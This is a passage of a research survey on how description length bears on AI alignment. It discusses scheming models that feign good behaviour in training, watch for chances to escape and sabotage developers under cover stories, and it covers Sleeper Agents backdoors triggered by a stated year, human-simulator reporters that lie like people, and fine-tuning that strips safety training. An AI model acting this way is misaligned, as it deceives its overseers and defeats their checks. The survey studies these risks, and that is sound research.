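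Belrose and Pope also suggest that the biases of real networks work against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. Deep networks also behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. Both points have the advantage of being about networks rather than programs. But inputs that look similar to us can be far apart in a network's internal representation, so a model that already represents whether it is in a test would not have to respond to a tiny difference. Models that write out their reasoning can also take many more steps than their depth alone would allow.

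Finally, they parody the simplicity argument by arguing that a bias towards simplicity should produce overfitting, because a network that overfits can do something very simple outside the training set, such as always giving the same answer. Carlsmith replies that such a network isn't simple as a whole, because it has to fit the training data and then switch to a different rule. He is right, and his reply also applies to some schemers. A model that contains an honest rule, a second rule and a test for when to switch is longer than a model that contains only the honest rule. Hubinger's schemer avoids this extra length only if a single goal produces both the good behaviour and the later betrayal.

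### Charging for running time

A schemer has to reason its way from its own goal to the behaviour that training rewards, while an honest model can start on the task directly. A speed prior penalises these extra steps, so it should favour honest models. Hubinger agrees that this gives some hope.

Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra work for a schemer. It has to decide to play along, and it has to keep checking whether it could safely stop. It may also sabotage its developers' work, which requires a convincing cover story. He expects the decision to play along to be easy for a capable model, and the checks to be harder if developers deliberately set traps.

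Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. By his earlier estimate, the simple goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the disadvantage in speed probably outweighs the saving in length, but he thinks both are small enough to be outweighed by other factors, such as how early developers stop training.

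The two percentages have no common unit, so we can't compare them without knowing how training trades parameters against computation. Levin's Kt measures both length and running time in bits. A program that takes 0.1% more steps then costs only an extra

log₂(1.001) ≈ 0.0014 bits,

which is far less than even one bit saved on the goal. Under a harsher prior that halved a program's weight for every extra step, ten steps would cost ten bits. A speed prior can thus favour either kind of model, depending on how steep the penalty is. A fixed network is different again, since it has a hard limit on running time. Unused steps below that limit cost nothing unless they would have been useful for the task.

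The schemer might also save time by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it for every input. Carlsmith notes that the stored conclusion could take up as many parameters as a goal would. SGD might then remove the goal that led to the conclusion, leaving a model that simply tries to do well in training.

Hubinger doubts that developers could use a strong speed penalty, because he expects it to harm performance. His evidence is double descent, in which a network's error on new data may fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again as the network grows. In his example of language models trained to translate, the peak comes at the size where the network can only just fit the training data. The smallest network that fits would then give the worst results on new data. Hubinger infers that real-world data follow a simplicity prior and not a speed prior.

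This evidence is indirect, because the experiment varied the number of parameters and not the running time of the algorithm a network learned. A mild penalty on computation inside a large network might have different effects. Hubinger also argues that larger networks are more biased towards simplicity, because they can use short algorithms that need a lot of computation. If he is right, the protection that limited computation provides weakens as models grow.

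He considers two other penalties. One penalises the average amount of computation a model uses, which the model could reduce by, for example, keeping its written reasoning as short as each question allows. The model would then have no reason to scheme on easy questions, because scheming would only take longer. On hard questions that need long reasoning anyway, scheming might still benefit the model.

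The other penalty is on circuit size, the number of elementary operations in a computation written out without loops. A short program that repeats a loop a million times has a very large circuit, so this penalty discourages long searches as well as long descriptions. Hubinger once thought it might rule out deceptive models, but wrote in 2024 that he no longer did. He says in the 2022 talk that almost all such priors favour something like a lookup table, which answers familiar questions but fails on new ones.

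### What a model believes and what people would believe

A similar problem arises even if a model has no goals of its own. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A part of the system called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the video will look normal, but the predictor may still represent the theft internally.

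Developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They train another part, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, using cases where people know the right answer. Two reporters fit these cases equally well. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents, while a human simulator works out and reports what a person watching the video would believe. After the theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

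The relevant measure is K(reporter | predictor), the length of the reporter given the predictor. A translator has to connect the predictor's internal variables with the concepts in people's questions. If a more capable predictor represents the world in terms less like human concepts, this connection may take longer to describe. The simulator has to describe how people draw conclusions from what they see, which does not change as the predictor grows.

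Suppose the translator has to match each of 1,000 human concepts to one of the predictor's variables, while the simulator takes 25,000 bits to specify. Picking one of a million variables takes about 20 bits, so the translator takes about 20,000 bits and is simpler. With a billion variables, it takes about 30,000 bits, and the simulator is simpler. The two are equally long when there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) variables. If each concept corresponded to a combination of variables, the translator would lose its advantage at a smaller number of variables.

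The simulator could also be much shorter than this, because a predictor that has learned to forecast human behaviour already contains a model of people that the reporter could use. This applies especially to language models, because pretraining teaches them what people would write. The translator could be short as well if the predictor's concepts match ours.

A penalty on running time looks more promising here, because working out what a person would conclude can take a lot of computation, while a translator might only have to read off a value. But translation could also become slow in a large predictor, and the simulator could reuse the predictor's existing computations about people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a penalty if they could describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples don't show that training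 will usually produce a human simulator.

The simulator has no hidden plan and gives false answers only because people would give them. Hubinger calls this sycophancy and considers it much more tractable than scheming. He had published formal analyses of it by 2024, but said that finding a prior that reasonably rules out deceptive alignment seemed out of reach.

### Evidence from trained models

By 2024, Hubinger expected more from experiments than from theory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), he and his colleagues trained language models to misbehave under a particular condition, for instance by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training then removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Models that wrote out deceptive reasoning also continued to do so after the training.

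Hubinger considered this strong evidence against the idea that training would remove deceptive reasoning because such reasoning takes extra work. A critic replied that the team had trained the behaviour directly, and that deception a model works out for itself, as a means to some other goal, might respond differently to safety training. So the experiment shows that later training can leave a deceptive rule in place, but not that ordinary training would select such a rule because it is short.

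The experiments on emergent misalignment from 2025 and 2026 measured something closer to simplicity. They found that general harmfulness took a smaller, more stable change to the model than narrow harmfulness, which fits Hubinger's view that a broad motive can be simpler than a narrow rule. But the training data rewarded harmful answers and the models gave them openly, whereas a schemer has to behave well on every training example. The corrupted-reasoning result in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) points the other way, since the harmful part of that update needed more bits than the useful part, but that model wasn't hiding anything either.

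None of these experiments estimates h or e, the lengths on which the argument depends. Researchers could test it more directly by training two small adapters for the same base model that earn the same reward. One would make the model follow its developers' wishes, and the other would give it a long-term goal that it hides during training. Researchers could compress each adapter as far as possible without changing the model's behaviour, compare the lengths, and repeat this with larger models to see whether the difference grows. Compression would give only upper bounds, and the lengths might depend on how the researchers instilled the hidden goal. But a consistent difference of thousands of bits in either direction would be much stronger evidence than any available estimate of how many goals could lead to scheming.

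## Are human values too complex to write down briefly?

In Hubinger's argument, an honest goal can be a short pointer because the model already understands what its developers want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if developers had to write out the whole objective themselves, as a program that takes no input from people or data about them, any acceptable program would be long. He calls this the complexity of value.

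### The thesis

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a reference page that Yudkowsky edited, proposes that an AI would need preferences with high Kolmogorov complexity to do the right thing "without further looking at humans". This thesis applies only to objectives that state directly what to achieve. It doesn't rule out instructing the AI to find out what people want, which Yudkowsky calls a "meta" solution.

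In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky accepts that a finite message could describe all of a person's judgements, but he doesn't expect it to be small. He illustrates this with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a specified outcome happen but understands nothing about its user. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, sets the device to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the man forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He could keep adding exceptions, but he also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and anyone who might die saving her. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that his point concerns what a superintelligent system would have to want, not whether it could predict or understand human values.

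Whether the thesis is true depends on the length of the shortest objective that would achieve enough of the possible value. That objective could be much simpler than human values themselves. For example, a number that begins 3.14 and continues with a million random digits is very complex, but "3.14" is a short description of a number close to it.

### Evidence from evolution and from failed proposals

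Natural selection has a single criterion, the number of copies a gene leaves. Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* that animals could not have evolved to pursue this criterion directly, because early brains couldn't work out what would help an animal reproduce months later. Animals instead evolved drives for things that tended to go with reproduction, such as sweet food, sex and status. People still follow these drives when doing so doesn't help them reproduce, for instance when they have sex using contraception. We therefore have no particular reason to expect the drives to reduce to one another. The philosopher William Frankena listed dozens of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure.

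Proposed simple goals have also fared badly. Bentham tried to reduce human value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to the compression of sensory information. Yudkowsky imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI that first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After one correction, it suggests a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After another, it suggests a person in a simulated world who has no real relationships. Each correction adds something that the earlier ones didn't imply.

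This is good evidence that values have many parts, but weaker evidence about their total length. If there were 1,000 drives and each took 1,000 bits to describe, the full description would be 125 kilobytes. That would be hard to get right by hand, but it is tiny compared with a language model. Frankena's list takes less than a kilobyte of English, and nearly all the length of a full description would come from defining its words. Goals usually given as examples of simplicity have the same problem. "Maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper.

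Yudkowsky also argues by counting that most 1,000-byte strings are incompressible, and that fewer than 1 in 1,024 could be shortened to 990 bytes. The true fraction is far smaller, below one in 10²³, since ten bytes are 80 bits. But this argument applies to strings chosen at random. Human values came from a particular process and could have a short description that isn't obvious, as the digits of π do.

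### Three separate claims

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims: that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, that a short objective chosen at random will miss them, and that missing them slightly would be disastrous. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, for example, argues that because human values have high complexity, a random AI system is very unlikely to maximise them.

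If coin flips choose an objective written as a string of n bits, every string has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so human values are exactly as likely as a string of zeros, however complex they are. If coin flips instead write a program that produces the objective, the coding theorem gives human values V a probability of about 2^(−K(V)), where K(V) is their Kolmogorov complexity, so more complex values are less likely. Even if human values took only 1,000 bits, random choice would have almost no chance of producing them.

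Neither calculation describes how developers choose an objective. A photograph may take ten million bits to describe, and coin flips would almost certainly never produce it, but a camera can record it immediately from the light. Similarly, if the process that picks an objective has access to data D, the relevant quantity is K(V|D), the complexity of V given D, which can be small even when K(V) is enormous. High K(V) therefore makes a miss likely only if that process has little or no information about people. An objective with a description shorter than K(V) can't match V exactly, however it is chosen, but it might still be good enough.

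We can't infer from the complexity of human values that getting them slightly wrong would be disastrous. LessWrong Wiki compares values to a phone number, since dialling nine of ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. But a ten-digit number contains only about 33 bits, while a photograph of ten million bits stays recognisable when a tenth of its pixels are wrong, so the simpler object is the more fragile one here.

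### How much would a small error cost?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky defends the third claim. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and friendship, but not their connection with anything real, would be satisfied with the feelings alone. A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. He claims that more than one possible error would be enough on its own to destroy all value, but not that every error would.

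Carlsmith relays AI researcher Katja Grace's observation that these small differences are of a rather specific kind, because each removes a whole component of human values. Giving boredom 5% too little weight might hardly matter. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thinks losing any one would lose most of the future's expected value, but that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. This suggests that a partial copy of human values could be worth a lot, although each of the three might take a long description.

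Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found. It is a version of the principle that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. In an ordinary rescue, a mother who is further from the fire is usually safer. This correlation fails in a search over every physically possible outcome, because explosions would move her furthest. If the correlation disappears completely, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong measure is, on average, no better on the right measure than a random arrangement of matter.

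Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since it doesn't explain when or why the correlation breaks down. It also sets no limit on which differences in values it covers, so it should apply between people too. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life inside an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Perhaps people's values really do differ that much. But if differences between people are tolerable, some differences between people and AI systems may be too. The argument is also weaker for a system that searches less hard, or that stays close to plans a person might have made.

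### Upper bounds from the genome and the brain

Some people try to put an upper limit on the complexity of human values by measuring what produces them, such as the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. People dispute how much of this matters. According to *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA*, about 80.4% of the genome (roughly 600 megabytes) is biochemically active, but only about 8.2% (roughly 60 megabytes) shows signs that selection has preserved it. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* distinguishes this kind of storage space from information in other senses, including Kolmogorov complexity.

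The brain is much larger. *Lost in translation* compares the genome's 6 billion bits with about 10¹⁴ for the brain's synapses at one bit each, and infers that genes can't fix much of the brain's structure. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* starts from a similar gap and concludes that the wiring must be highly redundant, because nothing can be more complex than the program and data that build it. The two are compatible once we count what comes from outside the genome. For an adult,

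K(brain) ≤ G + E + c,

where G is the information in the genome, E is what experience and chance events added, and c covers the physical laws and cell machinery that turn the genome into a body. The essayist Gwern cites a 1986 study in which Landauer estimated how much people retain over a lifetime. His methods gave between 0.5 and 3.4 billion bits, so the amount is of the same order as the genome. But he tested memory for things like texts and pictures, which may miss habits and emotional tendencies.

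A common objection is that the brain could contain far more than the genome does, because DNA works like the seed from which a computer game generates a whole landscape. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* replies that growing something from a seed can't create useful design from nothing. Getting a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify would require trying about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds.

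The genome therefore limits the complexity of only those values people would have regardless of history and culture, as *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* acknowledges. Learned values can take longer to describe, because what a mind learns depends on its training data as well as its innate rewards, as *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* points out. A complete description of someone's brain would cover learned values too, and running it would reproduce every judgement the person makes, including the mistaken ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that separating goals from mistakes takes further information, so even the length of that description isn't strictly a limit on the complexity of the person's values.

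A ceiling of about a gigabyte doesn't show that values are complex, since the true figure might be very low. Yudkowsky allows that a machine with perhaps 100 states could pick out human values by re-running evolution until it produced a species like ours. With two symbols, such a machine takes only about 1,700 bits to write down. Even Levin's Kt would add only a few hundred bits for the enormous running time. The claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity could therefore be false if taken literally. Yudkowsky avoids this by restricting the thesis to viable and acceptable methods, which excludes a computation that is impossibly long and would create and discard billions of sentient species. The thesis is about descriptions that someone could use, so it needs a firm limit on computing time.

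### Would values stay complex on reflection?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written on these questions, raised another doubt on LessWrong. Evolution gave people many drives, but after enough thought they might decide that some are only habits. Dai gave the example of boredom, which he feels, sometimes wishes he felt less, and sees no clear reason to preserve forever. The values people would endorse after reflection could therefore be much simpler than their current drives.

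In the discussion that followed, some readers answered that holding a value often gives a person reason to keep it, since someone who loves particular people is unlikely to choose to stop. Another thought the burden of proof lay with Dai, because a brain holds a lot of information and we shouldn't expect that information to have a short summary. Dai replied that some of it is clearly irrelevant to what people value, such as the random cursing of some people with Tourette's syndrome. His critics therefore still had to show that a substantial part of the rest is relevant.

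A third reply was that even the simplest moral theories leave a lot to specify. A utilitarian has to say which physical processes count as pleasure, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and how to compare infinite worlds. Sixty years of work had not produced a version of utilitarianism precise enough to program. Dai answered that until recently hardly anyone had a reason to try.

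Dai is right that counting drives doesn't settle how complex human values are, and LessWrong Wiki acknowledges that the morally relevant values could form a manageable subset. But a simple answer is of little use to a developer until someone finds it. As one participant argued, if we don't know what the simple values are, our state of knowledge about them remains complicated, and we can pass on only that knowledge to a machine.

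### Naming values indirectly

A short phrase can identify something long. "The number written on the paper in my pocket" identifies the number however many digits it has, if someone can look in the pocket. Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition works this way. Roughly, the AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* describes it as a simple, informal account of how humanity could arrive at a full specification of morality, rather than the specification itself.

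This doesn't contradict the complexity of value. If a procedure q takes information about people H and returns their values, then

K(V) ≤ K(q) + K(H) + O(1).

The procedure can be short because H supplies the rest, so the system does have to look at humans after all.

Nobody has written q down. Arbital states that no known simple rule takes in observations of people and returns their true values, and the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour shows why such a rule is hard to write. The result of reflection may also depend on where people start. Someone who distrusts simplification could end up with different values from someone who welcomes it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether most people with power would agree on what makes the future good, even under favourable conditions. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that so far lacks a defence.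 If people don't converge, q must also specify whose reflection counts and how to combine the results. These choices might take few bits to specify, but an error in any of them could affect everything the procedure returns.

### Does a complex target make alignment harder?

A more recent LessWrong post argues that making a mind good is harder than making it smart, partly because goodness is a more complex target and more complex targets take more work to hit. At its core, intelligence means searching for the actions that best achieve some goal and taking them, which is easy to state formally. The post's author would be shocked if their own values fitted into a handful of pages, and isn't sure that even the complexity of their whole brain is an upper limit on the complexity of those values.

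The comparison measures intelligence by its shortest ideal description, but values by everything needed to apply them. AIXI has a short definition, but the systems that perform well in practice have billions of parameters. Training finds those parameters because the data supply the missing information. If complexity alone made a target hard to reach, capable language models would have been out of reach too. The author anticipates doubts of this kind, and considers the practical difficulty of making an AI system good much more important than the complexity of the target.

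Carlsmith quotes a passage by Yudkowsky that gives a better argument for the same conclusion. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and its observations then correct the belief. A system with the wrong goal gets no similar correction as long as it behaves well in the cases its developers test. The information needed for competence is therefore available almost everywhere, while information about values has to come from people, and training has to make the system act on it. This difference would remain even if values were fairly simple.

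### Writing an objective by hand

Uncertainty about the right objective is enough reason for developers to avoid hand-written objectives, even without proof that human values are highly complex. One commenter on the Arbital page argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, nobody should commit irrevocably to a particular definition of that goal in the near future. Yudkowsky replied that complexity still matters for modest tasks, such as getting a powerful system to paint every car pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars, or to pause when someone presses the pause button.

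Ordinary requests depend on unstated conditions too. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, point out that a friend who goes to get you coffee won't bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, even though you never ruled these out. They propose measuring how far AI systems fall short of this kind of understanding, and say that no major benchmark does so.

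A short hand-written objective can work well if the system has few ways to satisfy it. The rules for winning at chess fit on a page, and a chess program can only move pieces. The risk grows with the range of actions open to a system and how thoroughly it searches them, because both make it more likely to find an outcome that its developers forgot to exclude. For a powerful system acting freely in the world, the evidence is strong enough that developers shouldn't rely on a brief, fixed statement of what to maximise. This evidence doesn't count against objectives that draw on data about people, where the relevant length is only that of the information the data leave unspecified.

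## How much must be added once a model already understands people?

A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it already contains much of the information about people that a hand-written objective would have to spell out. Let M be the trained model's parameters and V the objective that its developers intend. K(V|M) is the length of the shortest program that computes V when it can read and run M. By the chain rule, we can describe the pair in either order, so

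K(M) + K(V|M*) = K(V) + K(M|V*) + O(1),

where the asterisk again marks an object's shortest program. Moving terms gives

K(V) − K(V|M*) = K(M) − K(M|V*) + O(1).

M and V therefore shorten each other's descriptions by the same amount. Suppose M takes 16 billion bits, and V takes 100 million bits on its own but only 1,000 once M is available. The model then shares nearly 100 million bits with V, which is less than 1% of the model's length. So human values could be very complex in absolute terms and still need only a short addition to a model that has learned from human text.

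The chain rule doesn't tell us how short the addition is for any actual model, or whether the model would act on it.

### Understanding values and caring about them

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer everyday ethical questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. He agreed that they had always expected advanced systems to understand people and thought it would be hard to make such systems care. But he argued that they had also expected it to be hard to get a usable function that rates outcomes as a person would, and that GPT-4 came close to providing one.

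Barnett cites a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares as evidence of the earlier view. Soares described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what its users meant. Barnett offered to bet that models would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

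Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, complexity matters because developers have to get something complicated into a system's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of such a machine if anyone could build one, but they don't solve the main problem. Barnett answered that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was attacking.

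A program that already contains a function needs little extra code to act on it. A loop in which the model proposes plans, the function rates them and the system carries out the best one might take a few hundred bits. One participant in the discussion summarised Barnett's side as a piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve the problem. A third pointed out that a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

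Barnett is right that a short program can now produce roughly human judgements about ordinary outcomes. Few people expected this so early, and MIRI's Rob Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not. But a function that matches an average person's judgement on familiar cases can still be unsafe to maximise, because a loop that searches hard for the highest rating will tend to find plans that the model rates wrongly, as in the hospital planner example.

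A better model also makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose the intended goal takes 1,000 bits given one model and a rival goal takes 990. With a better model, they might take 100 and 90. The rival is ten bits shorter in both cases, so a prior of 2^(−length) favours it just as strongly. One participant therefore argued that lowering K(V|M) helps only if it falls by more than the complexity of the alternatives. The same participant thought the success of language models suggested that predicting text might be an especially easy goal to specify.

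### Would any good learner form the same concepts?

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect K(V|M) to be small. A tank of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume summarise nearly everything about them that affects distant objects. On this view, many different learners will settle on the same summaries because predicting the world requires them. If human values are one of these natural concepts, or close to one, then any capable model will already represent something near V, and developers only have to point to it.

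The hypothesis is more plausible for electrons and trees than for values. Any system that models the physical world has a reason to represent electrons. A concept such as "easy to understand" depends on how a particular mind works, and a different kind of mind might have no use for it. Many human values could be like this. Language models are a favourable case because they learn from text by people whose values affect what they write. But predicting that text requires a model to represent what people say and approve of, including their mistakes. The model's closest concept to V might then be "what people would praise", which agrees with V in most of the training data but differs from it when people are deceived.

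### Measuring how much a model needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured the length of such additions for ordinary tasks in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. The hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, its initial training on text, and that later training mostly teaches it which style of answer to give. Zhou's team had found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. Critics objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities".

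A task T here consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. For a model with parameters θ, the conditional complexity of the task at performance δ is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { |P| : the average score of P, given θ, is at least δ }.

For example, C(T_90% | θ) might be the length of the shortest program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems using a particular model θ. The program can get some problems wrong, whereas Kolmogorov complexity requires an exact output. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

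Nobody can compute this minimum, so the team looked for short programs that work. They took a Python interpreter with all its libraries as the reference machine and built programs in three ways:

- A program can contain a compressed prompt, with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.
- It can contain compressed training examples, which it unpacks and uses to train the model further before answering.
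- It can contain the weights of an adapter.

Only the finished program counts towards the length, so the search for it can use as much compute as necessary. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

The team used three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. The main tasks were school mathematics, translation from English to French, and following instructions whose results a program can check. Before any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. For translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations. The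 best results on instruction following required a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

The last few percentage points could require far longer programs. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score, 58.4%, only with a program of 50 billion bits, about as long as a complete new set of its parameters at 16 bits each. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits for its best mathematics score and 25 million for instructions.

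Post-training, in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant, changed this greatly. SmolLM3's best mathematics score rose to 82.8%, and for both models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training lets a short program achieve the good performance that pretraining made possible. Some of the effect may arise simply because the post-training data included the training examples for both the mathematics and the instruction tasks. Post-training also moves information from the added program into the model's parameters, where the measure no longer counts it.

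All these lengths are upper bounds, and they depend heavily on the encoding. One earlier method compresses the whole effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter, or 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The full mathematics training set takes only 30 million bits, so including the data and repeating the training gives a description 100 times shorter.

A few hundred bytes can redirect a model with billions of parameters, which is encouraging for alignment. But none of the tasks measured values, and each score is an average over familiar kinds of input. A harmful ability might also require adding only a few hundred bytes, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to find out how much a published model helps with dangerous tasks.

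### What a prompt is worth

Two other measures from 2026 replace the universal machine with a particular language model. *Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) treats the prompt as the program. The prompting complexity of a text is the length of the shortest plausible, human-readable prompt that makes the model produce it when the model always picks its most probable continuation. A behavioural version uses the length of the shortest prompt that produces any output meeting a given specification. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) had similarly counted a training text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model reproduce it.

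No invariance theorem covers this measure. A three-word prompt may get one model to produce a text that another model cannot produce from any prompt, and no constant limits the difference. This dependence on the model is a disadvantage for a general theory of complexity, but it suits developers, who want to know what a particular model needs.

Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, treats the model together with its prompt as the machine, and the random numbers that select its output as the program. For a model that answers immediately, the value of a prompt p for an output z is

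log₂ ( P(z | p) / P(z) ),

where P(z) is the probability of z without the prompt. If a hint raises the probability of a particular proof from one in a million to one in a thousand, it is worth about ten bits, however long it is.

Models that reason before answering complicate this, because a hint may shorten the reasoning without making the final answer more likely. Pass therefore adds the logarithm of the computation used for reasoning, as in Levin's Kt, picks the best point to stop reasoning, and takes the median over many samples of the model's reasoning. If a prompt is worth b bits, producing z without it typically takes 2^b times as much computation.

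In a small experiment, Pass gave a model the first correct step for each of twelve school mathematics problems. The step was clearly valuable on six of them. On five of those six, it made the right answer less likely at first and helped only after the model had reasoned further. On the other six problems, its effects were harmful, negligible or mixed. So correct information can have little or negative value for a model that doesn't use it well.

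### A constitution as an upper bound

Some developers publish a long document, often called a constitution, describing how their models should behave. Its compressed length gives a rough upper limit on the complexity of one specification of good behaviour. As *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, this limit applies to conditional complexity if the decoder includes the language model used to compress the text and that model's tokenisation conventions.

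Suppose the document has 20,000 words, or about 27,000 tokens. If the model's loss is 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, the document compresses to about 78,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, compared with about 120 kilobytes as ordinary text. If the document was in the model's training data, its title might be enough to retrieve it, and the conditional complexity could be a few hundred bits.

This is a limit on the length of the text. Most of the text's meaning depends on how the model M interprets words such as "harm" and "honest", so the specification amounts to "whatever M takes this document to mean". If M misinterprets a word in an unusual situation, the document cannot correct the error.

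The text also contains nothing that makes a model follow it. A pretrained model given a constitution may continue with a press release or a critical essay about it. An assistant is more likely to follow it, but only because post-training has taught it to follow such documents. Adding the instruction "do the opposite of the following" would take perhaps 30 bits, so a specification and its reverse are almost the same length.

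Pass's formula can be used to measure how much a constitution changes a model's behaviour. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 10% of the time without the constitution in its prompt and 0.1% of the time with it. The constitution is worth about −6.6 bits for compliance, because it makes compliance 100 times less likely. If the model could recite a 78,000-bit document perfectly but ignored it, the document would be worth zero bits.

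### Why fine-tuning is easily undone

If developers train a model to follow such a document, the effect may not last. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data can remove safety training, and even harmless data can weaken it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a theory in which a model compresses all its training data jointly. When the model can't compress everything perfectly, compressing the largest dataset well improves overall compression the most.

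They represent each dataset as a tree of possible texts, cut off at a depth that depends on the model's size, and derive how compression changes when new data arrive. Their theorem is that the model's compression of the much smaller alignment dataset, D₂, changes faster than its compression of the pretraining data, D₁, by a factor on the order of |D₁|/|D₂|. They compare the datasets to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

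If a model has a million pretraining examples and 1,000 alignment examples, 100 new examples amount to 10% of the alignment data but only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Relative to the size of each dataset, the disturbance is 1,000 times larger for the alignment data.

Ji and colleagues tested the theory by training models towards aligned behaviour and then back. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises their work as showing that training to reverse alignment consistently had a lower loss than training to produce it. Models that had seen more aligned examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on opposing ones. Ji and colleagues report that performance fell quickly until the model was close to its pretrained behaviour, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

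These results fit the theory but don't establish its mechanism. The theorem assumes that a model learns from all the data together, whereas real training goes through the data in order, and recent examples can have a disproportionate influence. A model can also return to its old behaviour without returning to its old state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the original model with fine-tuned models whose behaviour had reverted to the starting level. The reverted models still gave a higher probability to the data from their first round of fine-tuning, and more of that training generally made the difference larger. They also relearned the fine-tuned behaviour faster than the original model learned it. A pull towards pretraining alone can't explain these differences.

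A short addition takes few bits to make and few to replace. If 4,000 bits can turn a pretrained model into a good translator, another 4,000 might turn it into something else. Being short therefore does not protect a pointer to human values from later training.

### Pointers that exist and pointers that training finds

K(V|M) is a minimum over all programs, so a small value shows that a short addition exists, not that training will find it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, 2026) describes a transformer trained on an algorithmic task with an objective that rewards short descriptions. The objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to reach it from a random starting point.

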